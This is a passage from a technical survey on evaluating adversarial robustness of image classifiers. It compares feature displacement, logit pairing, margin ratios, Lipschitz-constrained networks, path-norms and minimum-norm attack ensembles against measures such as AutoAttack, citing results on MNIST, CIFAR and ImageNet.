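The usual way to score a defence is to attack each network with the method it was trained on. By that measure, the ℓ∞-trained network did best, losing 4.4, 8.9 and 17.3 percentage points of accuracy at 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255. The FGSM-trained network lost 10.5, 18.6 and 32.6 points under FGSM, and the ℓ2-trained network lost 11.2, 22.0 and 39.8 points under ℓ2 attacks at the matching budgets of 0.5, 1 and 2.

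Displacement in the three-dimensional M-PHATE embedding, divided by the median distance between clean points, gave the opposite result. Of the three defended networks, the ℓ∞-trained network had the largest displacement averaged over all three attacks (0.095, 0.153 and 0.233 at the same three budgets), and the FGSM-trained network had the smallest.

However, the accuracy ranking uses only each network's own attack, while the displacement ranking averages over three attacks. The ℓ∞ attack is also much weaker than FGSM at the same ε. For a gradient of (4, 1, −0.5) and ε = 0.1, FGSM changes the three pixels by 0.1, 0.1 and −0.1, while the ℓ∞ attack changes them by 0.1, 0.025 and −0.0125. At ε = 16/255, the perturbation of a whole digit had an average ℓ2 length of 0.32 for the ℓ∞ attack and 1.33 for FGSM.

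The disagreement disappears when every network faces the same attack. The table gives the loss of accuracy at 16/255, or 1 for the ℓ2 attack, in percentage points:

| Network trained on | Under FGSM | Under ℓ2 attack | Under ℓ∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 59.7 | 46.4 | 12.7 |
| FGSM | 18.6 | 23.9 | 4.1 |
| ℓ2 attack | 23.1 | 22.0 | 5.0 |
| ℓ∞ attack | 37.8 | 32.0 | 8.9 |

In every column, the ℓ∞-trained network loses the most accuracy of the three defended networks, as its displacement would predict. The same is true at 8/255 and 32/255. It loses little accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack mostly because that attack is weak, since even the undefended network loses only 12.7 points.

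The definition of robust accuracy supports this reading. An FGSM perturbation changes no pixel by more than ε, so the ℓ∞ budget allows it. The ℓ∞-trained network classifies 82.1% of digits correctly under the ℓ∞ attack at 16/255 but 53.1% under FGSM. Its robust accuracy at that budget is therefore at most 53.1%, and the FGSM-trained network's is at most 72.1%.

Under FGSM at 32/255, displacement and accuracy rank all four networks in the same order:

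| Network trained on | Normalised displacement | Accuracy under FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.21 | 53.3% |
| ℓ2 attack | 0.25 | 48.5% |
| ℓ∞ attack | 0.30 | 19.2% |
| Clean images only | 0.41 | 3.8% |

The size of the reduction in feature displacement still doesn't correspond to the amount of accuracy saved. ℓ∞ training lowers displacement by more than a quarter compared with the undefended network but saves only 15 points of accuracy.

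When both measures use each network's own attack, they also agree on the ℓ∞-trained and FGSM-trained networks, this time in favour of the ℓ∞-trained one. At 16/255, its displacement under its own attack is 0.09, against about 0.14 for the FGSM-trained network under FGSM. In the original 64-dimensional features, the values are 0.07 and 0.15. The reversal that Ismalej and colleagues describe comes largely from comparing accuracy under one attack with displacement under several.

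### Distances in the M-PHATE embedding

The embedding is a further reason for caution. M-PHATE builds a graph in which each point connects to similar points, then places the points in three dimensions so that well-connected ones lie close together. Clean images connect to other clean images and attacked images to other attacked ones. The only link between the two groups joins each image to its own attacked version, with a weight of

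exp(−(d/σ)²)

where d is the distance the features moved and σ is the mean of that distance over all images.

Dividing by σ removes most of the information about the absolute size of the displacement. Suppose an attack shifts every feature vector by the same vector. Then d equals σ for every image, and every link has a weight of exp(−1), or 0.37, whether the shift was 0.1 or 100. The distances among the attacked points don't change either, so M-PHATE would receive the same graph in both cases. Real attacks move different images in different directions, and the measured displacement grows with the budget, but it partly reflects changes in the arrangement of the points rather than how far they moved.

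Ismalej and colleagues also report results in the raw features, which can differ greatly from those in the embedding. They checked how often an attacked image's ten nearest clean images included its own clean version. For the standard network under FGSM at 16/255, this was true of 87.4% of images in the raw features but only 24.7% in the embedding.

The order of the networks can also change between the embedding and the raw features. Maximum mean discrepancy measures how far apart the clean points and the attacked points are as whole sets. Under the ℓ2 attack at a budget of 1, the ℓ∞-trained network has the largest discrepancy of the three defended networks in the embedding (0.0042, against 0.0038 and 0.0035) but the smallest in the raw features (0.0022, against 0.0024 and 0.0026). These differences are within the variation between seeds, so neither order is secure, but the raw features do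 not support the conclusion that the ℓ∞-trained network has the largest discrepancy.

### Logit pairing and its re-evaluation

In both of these studies, a small displacement could at least accompany real resistance to attack. Logit pairing showed how completely the two can come apart. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, added a term to the loss that pulls the logits for a clean image and its attacked version together:

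λ · average of D(f(x), f(x + δ))

D is an ℓ2 loss on the difference between the two logit vectors. They reasoned that ordinary adversarial training gives both images the same label but does not indicate that they are versions of one picture. They suggested that pairing intermediate features might also be useful.

On ImageNet, Kannan and colleagues reported 27.9% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, compared with 3.9% for their own adversarial training and 1.5% for the best earlier defence. Their attacks took at most ten steps and were targeted, meaning each was designed to produce one chosen wrong label.

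In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) attacked the models that Kannan and colleagues had released. Raising PGD from 20 steps to 100 reduced accuracy substantially. With up to 1,000 steps, the targeted attack left 0.6% of images correctly classified and produced the chosen wrong label for 98.6%. An untargeted attack, which accepts any wrong label, left 0.1% correctly classified. Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result but replied that their published figures came from other models, which they had not released. The 0.6% and the 27.9% were therefore measured on different networks.

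Engstrom and colleagues also plotted the loss around test images. Compared with the undefended model, the model trained with logit pairing sometimes had lower loss near the image and a bumpier loss surface around it. PGD needed more steps to increase the loss on this surface, but with perturbations of up to 16/255 it reduced both models' accuracy to about 0%.

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, extended the test to three datasets and to two variants that need less computation and use no attacked images. Clean logit pairing pulls together the logits of two random clean images, which usually belong to different classes. Logit squeezing penalises the size of the logits.

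They searched over PGD's step size and number of steps, then repeated the attack from up to 10,000 random starting points on MNIST and up to 100 on the other datasets. The budgets were 0.3 on MNIST and 16/255 on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. They used targeted attacks on Tiny ImageNet, which is a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Dataset and training | Accuracy, default PGD | Accuracy, strongest PGD |
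|---|---|---|
| MNIST, clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 4.1% |
| MNIST, logit squeezing | 70.6% | 5.0% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 95.2% | 88.0% |
| CIFAR-10, logit squeezing | 27.0% | 1.7% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial logit pairing | 23.6% | 10.7% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 16.0% | 6.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet, released logit pairing model | 31.8% | 3.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training | 25.5% | 16.3% |
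| Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training with logit pairing | 25.4% | 16.5% |

On Tiny ImageNet, the released logit pairing model ranks first of the three under default PGD and last by a wide margin under the strongest PGD. The two variants trained without attacked images lose nearly all their robust accuracy on MNIST. SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from the model's outputs, would not have exposed the problem, because it still left logit squeezing with 54.1% accuracy.

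Adversarial logit pairing did better than its variants that need less computation. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy under the strongest attack was 10.7%, higher than that of adversarial training, and on MNIST it roughly matched adversarial training. Mosbach and colleagues leave open whether such gains are real or would disappear under a stronger attack. On Tiny ImageNet, adding adversarial logit pairing to adversarial training raised accuracy under attack by 0.2 points and lowered clean accuracy by 4.2 points.

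Logit squeezing can also reduce the distances between clean and attacked logits simply by shrinking the logits. A developer who measured those distances under default PGD would have been wrong to infer from either the small distances or the 70.6% accuracy that the network was safe.

### Attacks through latent features

Gradient masking can make measured feature displacement too small and measured robust accuracy too high. *LAFEAT*, by Yu, Gao and Xu, works around gradient masking by using the network's intermediate features in the attack. It leaves the defended network unchanged and trains a small classifier on the output of each residual block. The attack maximises a weighted combination of two losses, one from the network's own logits and one from the classifier on a chosen block. The second loss provides a usable gradient when the first does not. The attack also borrows several improvements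 from earlier attacks, such as momentum and targeting each wrong class in turn.

They applied it to 20 CIFAR-10 defences, with up to 100,000 forward passes per image. Four of them, at budgets of about 8/255, are:

| Defence | Accuracy reported by its developers | AutoAttack | LAFEAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 56.43% | 53.08% | 52.94% |
| Feature scattering | 60.6% | 36.64% | 35.94% |
| Manifold regularisation | 77.68% | 1.35% | 0.21% |
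| Conformity loss | 32.32% | 0.28% | 0.03% |

Manifold regularisation and the conformity loss both add penalties meant to smooth the loss surface around each image. Feature scattering trains on perturbations chosen to maximise feature displacement, the distance between clean and attacked features. All three look much less robust under attacks that get around their gradients.

The network with manifold regularisation kept 77.68% accuracy under 100 steps of PGD, so feature displacements measured on those perturbations would mostly come from failed attacks. Yu and colleagues did not report displacements, but their attack must have moved the features across a decision boundary on almost every image that the network had classified correctly. They also found that perturbations aimed only at an early block of several defended networks could make the final prediction wrong. They conclude that a flat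 loss around an image does not imply that the network's internal features are equally stable.

Most of the drop in the table already appears under AutoAttack, which does not use internal features. LAFEAT lowers accuracy only slightly further on defences that AutoAttack had not broken, such as TRADES. Its results are therefore better evidence that weak attacks overestimate robustness than that every robust network has unstable internal features.

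The direction of a feature displacement matters as well as its size. *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* (Kumari, Singh and colleagues, 2019) measured how far PGD attacks on the pixels moved the activations at each layer of adversarially trained networks. It then used PGD to find the most damaging change to a layer's activations, within a limit proportional to the measured displacement. The networks were less accurate under these direct changes than under the pixel attacks, so the pixel attacks had evidently not moved the features in the most harmful directions.

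Kumari and colleagues then fine-tuned the network on both kinds of attack. Two epochs on CIFAR-10 raised accuracy under 100-step PGD from 46.19% to 53.04%, while fine-tuning with random noise in the same layer raised it only to 46.41%. Fine-tuning on such attacks can raise robust accuracy without reducing displacement, because it trains the later layers to tolerate displaced features.

Yu and colleagues obtained a much smaller benefit from a related idea. They adversarially trained a WideResNet-32-10 with extra classifiers on its internal blocks, so that the features from those blocks also had to support correct predictions under attack. Clean accuracy rose from 79.56% to 83.53%, but accuracy under LAFEAT rose only from 41.05% to 41.26%. The two methods differ in several ways. Kumari and colleagues also tested theirs only with PGD and a latent attack of similar strength, so their larger gain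 may not hold under a stronger attack.

### When the norm is a training target

Feature displacement is informative about robustness only if whatever makes it small also makes the network harder to attack. In networks trained without reference to displacement, steadier features may well be the main reason for a small value. When training penalises displacement, any change that lowers it reduces the penalty, including changes that have no effect on robust accuracy. Training can shrink the features, suppress movement that doesn't affect the head's output, or make the attack used in training fail.

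This failure can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose a feature is 0 on a clean image. As the image changes in one direction, the feature rises to 0.1 a fifth of the way to the perturbation budget, returns to 0, and then climbs to 5 near the limit. PGD starts close to the clean image, follows the slope to the small peak, and stops there with a displacement of 0.1. The penalty then lowers that peak but leaves the one at 5 unchanged, because the attack has not found it. After more training, the measured displacement may be 0.01, ten times smaller, while the worst perturbation is as harmful as before.

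If a network is trained to minimise feature displacement under an attack, a small displacement under the same attack shows only that training minimised its objective, which the developer already knew from the training loss. Independent evidence requires a perturbation that training did not use, found by a stronger attack, from more starting points or through other layers.

A penalised norm can mislead even where nothing blocks the attack, as separate tests of the mask and the penalty by Madaan and colleagues suggest. The CIFAR-10 results are:

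| Training | Vulnerability | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 0.050 | 49.85% |
| With the penalty | 0.024 | 51.52% |
| With the mask | 0.022 | 55.63% |

The penalty halved the vulnerability and gained 1.7 points of accuracy. The mask, trained on the classification loss, reached almost the same vulnerability but gained 5.8 points. Ranking the models by vulnerability still gives the correct order of accuracy, as it does on CIFAR-100, but reducing displacement by penalising it gained much less accuracy than a similar reduction that arose as a by-product. For the CLIP encoders, the order reverses. FARE, which trains on the distance from the original embedding, had smaller attacked distances than TeCoA but lower robust accuracy on ImageNet.

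### TRADES as a counterexample

Despite these failures, penalising a network's response to attacks can work. TRADES also penalises a difference between clean and attacked outputs, and its robustness has held up under both AutoAttack and LAFEAT.

The penalties differ in how they choose the attacked image. In TRADES, the training attack maximises the same difference that the penalty then reduces. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) writes this difference as the KL divergence between the output probabilities on the two images. Adversarial logit pairing instead uses an image that raises the classification loss or, on ImageNet, one that moves the prediction towards a chosen wrong label. It then reduces the distance between that image's logits and those of the clean image, so it can miss a larger change in logits elsewhere within the perturbation budget.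 Engstrom and colleagues point out that the loss they analysed also requires correct labels only on clean images, unlike ordinary adversarial training.

The two penalties also measure different changes. Adding 5 to all ten logits moves the logit vector by 15.8 in the ℓ2 norm, so logit pairing penalises it heavily. The output probabilities stay the same, so the KL divergence is zero. Kannan and colleagues knew of this difference and thought it might help training, since logit pairing did better on MNIST than a method based on KL divergence. They ran that comparison before the stronger attacks appeared, so it does not show which penalty gives more robustness.

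TRADES may also owe its success to more than reduced feature movement. Zhang and colleagues say their penalty is meant to push the decision boundary away from the data, which would increase the distance an attack has to cover. TRADES features are not especially stable compared with those of other defences. In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Madaan and colleagues, the TRADES network had a vulnerability of 0.045, a third higher than the network trained adversarially with weight pruning, but its accuracy under attack was nearly 5 points higher.

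## Measures that correct for scale and margin

Feature displacements are easier to compare between models when divided by the distance the features would have to move to change the label. Other proposed corrections set the network's Lipschitz constant in advance, use quantities that rescaling cannot change, or measure distances in pixels instead of features. The more completely a measure corrects for scale, margin and direction, the closer it comes to measuring robust accuracy itself.

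### Displacement divided by margin

Let y be the class the model predicts for a clean image and m_j its lead over class j. The flip condition suggests two ratios for each image:

Displacement ratio: Q = ‖Δh‖ / (min over j of m_j / ‖w_y − w_j‖)

Margin-loss ratio: R = max over j of (fall in m_j under attack) / m_j

Q divides the feature displacement by the distance to the nearest decision boundary in feature space, and the label can't change while Q is below 1. R uses only the logits, and the label changes exactly when R exceeds 1. *Enhancing Classifier Conservativeness and Robustness by Polynomiality* (2022) introduced a measure closely related to R, the "magnitude-margin ratio", which compares the change in the prediction margin with the original margin.

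Suppose a two-class head computes the lead as the first feature plus half the second, minus 1. An attack moves the features from (1, 2) to (1, 1), so the lead falls from 1 to 0.5 and the label stays the same. One can then rescale the features, adjusting the head to match, or rescale the logits:

| Change to the network | Displacement | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.12 | 0.5 |
| Both features × 10 | 10 | 1.12 | 0.5 |
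| First feature × 10 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.5 |
| Second feature × 10 | 10 | 10.0 | 0.5 |
| All logits × 10 | 1 | 1.12 | 0.5 |

Multiplying both features by 10 moves the boundary ten times further away, so Q does not change. But when each feature has its own factor, Q ranges from 0.51 to 10.0, although the classifier is the same. A Q of 0.51 is enough to prove that this attack can't change the label, while a Q of 10.0 is inconclusive. R is 0.5 in every row.

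R also accounts for direction. In the original network, the features moved 1.12 times the distance to the boundary without crossing it, because much of the movement was parallel to the boundary. Q includes all of that movement, while R includes only the part that reduced the lead.

R, the margin an image loses under attack divided by its original margin, is hardly a separate predictor of robust accuracy. The share of test images that a model classifies correctly and for which R stays below 1 is the model's accuracy under that attack. R adds only how close each image came to being misclassified, which is much closer at R = 0.95 than at R = 0.1. Averaging R over images would discard some of this information, since an image with a margin of 0.01 that loses 1 point has an R of 100 and outweighs dozens of others. A median or a histogram is safer.

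*Enhancing Classifier Conservativeness and Robustness by Polynomiality* compared histograms of its ratio for networks with the usual softmax and with its alternative, softRmax. The ratios were clearly smaller with softRmax on the MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 test sets, which the paper interpreted as a sign of greater robustness. But replacing the softmax can change the gradients that an attack follows, so some of the difference may come from a weaker attack.

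### Attacks that depend on the scale of the logits

Multiplying all logits by the same number leaves R unchanged for a given perturbation, but PGD may no longer find that perturbation. With two classes, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is proportional to the probability of the wrong class, 1/(1 + e^m) for a margin m. At a margin of 10, this probability is 0.000045. Multiplying every logit by 20 raises the margin to 200 and lowers the probability to about 10⁻⁸⁷, which rounds to zero in single precision. PGD then has no gradient to follow, although the predicted labels and the input margins have not changed.

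*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), which introduced FAB, describes this failure. FAB avoids it by using gradients of the differences between logits, and the paper proves that rescaling or shifting the logits does not change the attack's result. *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2022) multiplied a model's logits by factors from 0.001 to 1,000. The model's accuracy changed markedly under PGD but stayed stable under the paper's own version of PGD, which is guided by the angles between the feature vector and the rows of the head.

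One of AutoAttack's two versions of PGD uses a loss designed for the same purpose, the difference of logits ratio. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) defines it as

DLR = −(correct class's logit − highest other logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit)

If the logits are 9, 6 and 3 and the first class is correct, the loss is −3/6, or −0.5. Multiplying the logits by 10 gives −30/60, which is still −0.5. Computing R on perturbations from this attack or from FAB would remove its dependence on the logit scale, but other kinds of gradient masking could still make R too small.

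### Margin consistency

Computing the logit margin takes a single forward pass and no attack. A model is perfectly margin-consistent if its logit margins and input margins put all images in the same order. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) prove in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* that this holds if and only if, for every budget, a threshold on the logit margin separates the images whose classification an attacker can change within the budget from the rest.

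They tested 32 robustly trained models, 19 for CIFAR-10 and 13 for CIFAR-100, most from RobustBench. To estimate input margins, they ran FAB on all 10,000 test images with no limit on the size of the perturbation. As a check, they compared robust accuracy under AutoAttack with the share of images that were correctly classified and had an input margin above 8/255. The two differed by an average of 1.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.48 on CIFAR-100.

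In 30 of the 32 models, the Kendall correlation τ between the two margins was between 0.68 and 0.85. (The text of the paper gives the maximum as 0.86.) At 0.85, about 92% of image pairs have the same order under both margins. The table shows six of the models. False alarms are robust images that fall below a threshold set to catch 95% of the vulnerable ones.

| Dataset | Training | Network | τ | False alarms | Robust accuracy |
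|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Margin maximisation (2020) | WideResNet-28-4 | 0.28 | 82.6% | 41.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Margin maximisation (2023) | WideResNet-28-10 | 0.43 | 83.4% | 63.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | MART | ResNet-18 | 0.68 | 29.8% | 39.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | ResNet-18 | 0.75 | 23.2% | 36.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | WideResNet-34-10 | 0.75 | 24.9% | 53.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial | PreActResNet-18 | 0.83 | 18.1% | 19.0% |

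The first two rows are the exceptions. Both models were trained with methods that try to enlarge input margins, which may be related to the weak correlation, though two models are too few to tell. Their features still contain some of the missing information about input margins. Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small network to predict input margins from the features, and using its predictions raised τ from 0.28 to 0.57 for one model and from 0.43 to 0.62 for the other. This correction takes extra computation because it requires estimated input margins for 5,000 training images.

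The head explains little of the disagreement between the margins. Replacing the logit margin with the exact distance to the nearest boundary in feature space, which accounts for the differences between head rows, raised τ by at most 0.04.

τ does not track robust accuracy either. The CIFAR-100 model in the table has the highest τ of the six and the lowest robust accuracy, while the second exception is more robust than all the others. The most robust of the 32 models, at 67.7%, has an unremarkable τ of 0.73. This is unsurprising, since τ measures only whether the images are in the right order, and a model can order them correctly even if all its input margins are tiny.

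A Lipschitz feature map does not guarantee margin consistency. If the logit margin can fall by at most L per unit of input change, and it has to reach zero at the decision boundary, then

logit margin ≤ L · input margin

If L = 10, an image with an input margin of 0.1 can have a logit margin of at most 1, and an image with an input margin of 0.2 can have a logit margin of at most 2. Their logit margins could then be 0.9 and 0.5, respectively, which would rank the images in the wrong order. This is possible because the inequality sets only an upper limit on the logit margin.

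Ngnawé and colleagues suspect that margin consistency arises when the feature map preserves distances up to a constant factor κ, at least in directions that lead straight to the decision boundary. Consistent with this, they found that the input margin correlates with the distance between an image's features and those of its nearest adversarial example. If they are right, κ could be the same for all images in one model but differ between models. Logit margins would then rank the images within each model correctly but could not rank the models.

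The thresholds differ widely between models. Catching 95% of the images vulnerable at 8/255 requires a logit margin threshold of 11.04 for the adversarially trained ResNet-18, but only 1.69 for one WideResNet-28-10 with a robust accuracy of 61.0%. An image with a logit margin of 5 would therefore count as vulnerable in the first model and safe in the second.

Comparing models requires calibrating the threshold for each one. Ngnawé and colleagues draw 500 random test images, estimate their input margins with an attack and choose the logit margin threshold that best reproduces robust accuracy on this subset. They then estimate robust accuracy on the full test set as the share of images that the model classifies correctly with a logit margin above the threshold. They report accurate estimates for the strongly consistent models but not for the two exceptions. Robust accuracy measured on the 500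 images alone would have a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points when it is near 50%. The logit margins of the other 9,500 images can reduce that error, and they help more when τ is high. The method takes less computation than attacking the full test set, but it still requires an attack on each model.

### Networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1

Another way to make margins comparable is to restrict the networks. If every layer has an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so does the whole network, and the safe radius is the margin divided by √2. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, define certified robust accuracy as the share of test images for which

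correct class's score > highest other score + √2 · ε

At the usual ℓ2 budget of 36/255 (0.141), an image is certified only if the correct class's score exceeds the runner-up's by more than 0.20. An image with scores of 0.9 for the correct class and 0.6 for the runner-up is certified. If the runner-up scored 0.75 instead, the image would not be certified, even though the model labels it correctly and perhaps no attack would succeed. The calculation takes one forward pass per image, and the share of images certified is a proven lower bound on robust accuracy.

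The limit prevents a network from raising its certified accuracy by inflating its scores, but shrinking the scores can still lower it. Halving all the scores keeps the Lipschitz constant below 1 and changes no predicted label, with or without an attack. But the first image's margin would fall from 0.3 to 0.15, and the image would no longer be certified. Two networks with the same robust accuracy can therefore have different certified accuracies. Ranking them by certified accuracy compares only the robustness that can be proved from their margins, and Prach and Lampert call this measure a conservative proxy for actual robust accuracy.

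Running an attack on the same network shows how conservative the proxy is. Some certificates are tight. The provable network on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard has a certified accuracy only 0.4 points below its accuracy under attack, though its clean accuracy is low. The margin needed for a certificate also depends on the budget. To certify a CIFAR-10 image against the standard ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, a 1-Lipschitz network would need a margin of 2.46, about twelve times the margin needed for an ℓ2 budget of 36/255.

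Prach and Lampert write that the robust accuracy of such networks is still far below what they believe is possible, even on simple datasets and for small perturbations. Methods with very different memory and computation requirements reach similar accuracy. Prach and Lampert attribute the low accuracy mainly to a lack of training data rather than to the restriction on the layers, and prove that robust learning can require far more data than ordinary learning.

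In their construction, each example has 16 features equal to +1 or −1, and an arbitrary rule assigns a label, also +1 or −1, to each of the 65,536 possible combinations. A 17th feature equals the label times a tiny number. A classifier that reads only the 17th feature is right on every clean example, but an attacker can set that feature to zero with a tiny perturbation. A robust classifier therefore has to predict the label from the other 16 features, and 1,024 training examples reveal the labels of at most 1/64 of the combinations. With that much data, no learning algorithm can average more than about 50.8% robust accuracy over all rules, although a perfectly robust classifier exists for each rule.

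Real images are less extreme, but more training data reliably increased robust performance on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The restricted architectures could also fit the training images robustly, so a lack of flexibility does not seem to limit their performance on test images.

*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) uses a training penalty to encourage a chosen Lipschitz constant L instead of building it into the layers. The penalty applies when random noise added to a training image moves its features by more than L times the length of the noise. The classifier picks the class of the nearest prototype, an example image embedded by the same network. Its margin in feature space is half the difference between the distances to the nearest wrong prototype and the nearest right one, and dividing this margin by L gives the safe radius. With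 distances of 5 and 2, the margin is 1.5, so with L = 3 the safe radius is 0.5.

Khan and colleagues point out that lowering L does not automatically enlarge this radius, because the margin shrinks too. On MNIST, their combined method kept about 52.9% accuracy under PGD at a budget of 0.20, while the accuracy of the models without the constraint nearly collapsed. They present this robustness as empirical rather than certified, because random noise can miss the directions in which the features move fastest. The network's true constant may therefore be well above the chosen L, in which case dividing by L would overstate the safe radius.

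### Quantities that rescaling cannot change

For ReLU networks, one can also replace layer norms with the path-norm, which rescaling leaves unchanged. A path runs from an input through one neuron in each layer to an output, and its value is the product of the weights along it. The path-norm is the sum of the absolute values of all paths, including those that start at a neuron's offset. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 doesn't change the path-norm, because the two factors cancel on every path through that neuron.

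The path-norm corrects two of the cases in which layer norms are misleading. With W₁ = diag(10, 0.1) and W₂ = diag(0.1, 10), the product of the spectral norms is 100, but the true Lipschitz constant is 1. The two non-zero paths each have a value of 1, so the path-norm is 2. With W₁ = diag(1000, 0) and W₂ = diag(0, 1000), the product of the spectral norms is a million, but every path contains a zero, so the path-norm and the network's output are both zero.

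The path-norm can still be much too large when paths cancel. Suppose one input feeds two identical hidden neurons with a weight of 1, and the output adds 1,000 times the first and subtracts 1,000 times the second. The output is always zero, but the path-norm is 2,000. The path-norm also covers all inputs rather than the neighbourhood of test images. It grows with the scale of the logits, so it would have to be compared with the margins.

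*A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* concerns a different kind of change. For a fixed input x, it compares the outputs of two networks with the same architecture and different parameters θ and θ′:

‖output(θ) − output(θ′)‖₁ ≤ max(‖x‖∞, 1) · ‖Φ(θ) − Φ(θ′)‖₁

Φ lists the values of all paths, and no parameter may have opposite signs in the two networks. The distance on the right is the path-metric. It can bound the damage from removing or rounding weights, but not the effect of an attack that changes x. For changes to the input, the paper cites earlier work by Gonon and colleagues that uses the path-norm of a single network. Computing that norm requires one forward pass, which took 15 milliseconds for a ResNet-18 on a data-centre GPU. The theory covers pooling and skip connections but not attention, so it does not apply to vision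 transformers.

Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023), in *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, correct for the scale of the input. They define the sensitivity of a model f at an image z as

S(z) = ‖z‖₂ · ‖∇f(z)‖₂

where ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to the pixels. Converting pixel values from a range of 0 to 1 to one of 0 to 255 makes ‖z‖ 255 times larger and the gradient 255 times smaller, so S stays the same. They use S to study simple two-layer models in theory and find, for example, that models with random first-layer weights and a tanh activation have much higher sensitivity than those with a squaring activation.

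S does not correct for the scale of the output, which Bombari and colleagues assume is constant. Replacing f with the logit margin and dividing by that margin would correct for scale, but the result would still use the slope at the clean image, so it could miss a steep region nearby.

Measures based on order rather than distance are also only partly protected against rescaling. Ismalej and colleagues describe their nearest-neighbour count as invariant to any rescaling of the representation space. This is true if every feature is multiplied by the same factor, but multiplying a single feature by 10 can change which neighbours are nearest. The count also doesn't depend on the head, so it doesn't show whether the attacked image has crossed a decision boundary.

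### Minimum perturbations measured in pixels

Pixel distances are comparable across models because they do not depend on the scale of a model's features or logits. A minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest perturbation that makes a model misclassify an image, rather than for any such perturbation within a fixed budget. Scionis and colleagues adapted AutoAttack's version of PGD for this purpose. Their attack shrinks the allowed radius after each success, expands it after each failure, and keeps the smallest successful perturbation. The norm of that perturbation is an upper bound on the distance to the nearest misclassified input.

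These lengths determine robust accuracy at every budget. Suppose the smallest perturbations for five images are 0, 3/255, 6/255, 9/255 and 12/255, where 0 means that the model is wrong without an attack. Robust accuracy is then 60% at 4/255 and 40% at 8/255. Plotting robust accuracy against the budget gives the robustness–perturbation curve.

Different attacks succeed on different images, so Scionis and colleagues combined several and kept the shortest perturbation for each image. They chose the combination greedily, repeatedly giving more forward and backward passes to the attack with the largest improvement per pass. They built these ensembles on 17 models and tested them on 13 others, with limits of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes per image.

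At the standard budgets, the largest ensemble was stronger than AutoAttack under ℓ2, where its estimates of robust accuracy on the 13 test models averaged 1.5 points lower, and slightly weaker under ℓ∞, where they averaged 0.2 points higher. For one ImageNet model at an ℓ2 budget of 3, robust accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the ensemble, so AutoAttack overestimated the model's robustness by at least 4.8 points.

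To rank models without choosing a budget, they introduced the Defense Optimality Index (DOI). It divides the area under a model's curve by the area under the "defense frontier", the curve of a hypothetical model that is as hard to fool on each image as the pool's most robust model for that image. The area under a curve equals the average smallest perturbation that fools the model, which is 6/255 for the five images above. The DOI is therefore a model's average input margin as a share of the frontier's.

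Models can rank differently by this index than on the leaderboard. Among the CIFAR-10 models, the one with the highest ℓ∞ DOI, 87.7%, has a robust accuracy of 66.5% under AutoAttack at 8/255. Two others reach 67.8% but have DOIs of 83.8% and 83.7%. On ImageNet, the model with the highest robust accuracy at 4/255, 53.9%, ranks fourth by DOI. An average counts every increase in an image's margin equally, including one from 20/255 to 30/255, which has no effect on robust accuracy at 8/255. The DOI is useful when the attacker's budget is unknown, but it is not a better estimate of robust accuracy at a known budget.

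A model's DOI rank still depends on the norm. The CIFAR-10 model with the highest ℓ∞ DOI falls in the bottom half under ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ0 (the number of changed values). Adding a model to the pool can lower every other model's DOI, but it can't change their order because they all share the same denominator.

Scionis and colleagues suggest using the ensemble that needs the least compute to reject weak candidates. They reject a new model if its curve after 4,000 passes lies entirely below an established model's curve after 12,000, since more passes can only lower the new model's curve. This is sound as long as the established model's curve is accurate, but that curve is also an upper bound, so a stronger attack could lower it and reverse the order. All the attacks in the pool use gradients, so a model with masked gradients could appear more robust than it is. AutoAttack partly guards against this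 by including Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients.

### Cost compared with AutoAttack

The costs below count forward and backward passes separately:

| Measure | Passes per image | What it allows one to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Margin-loss ratio R with 20-step PGD | About 40 | Models, if PGD works equally well on them |
| Logit margin | 1 | Images within one model |
| Logit margin with a calibrated threshold | 1, plus an attack on about 500 images | Models with high margin consistency |
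| Certified accuracy of 1-Lipschitz networks | 1 | Proven lower bounds |
| Path-norm | 1 for the whole network | Loose global bounds, before correcting for margin |
| Scale-invariant sensitivity | 2 | Local slopes, if the outputs have the same scale |
| Minimum-norm ensemble | Up to 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 | Models at every budget |
| AutoAttack, ℓ∞ | 192 to 6,691 | Models at one budget |

The range for AutoAttack comes from the 13 test models of Scionis and colleagues. The lowest figure is for a model with no robust accuracy, so AutoAttack needs little compute to reject very weak models. Plotting a whole curve of robust accuracy against perturbation budget takes a lot of compute, because AutoAttack has to run again at each budget. A minimum-norm ensemble covers all budgets in one run.

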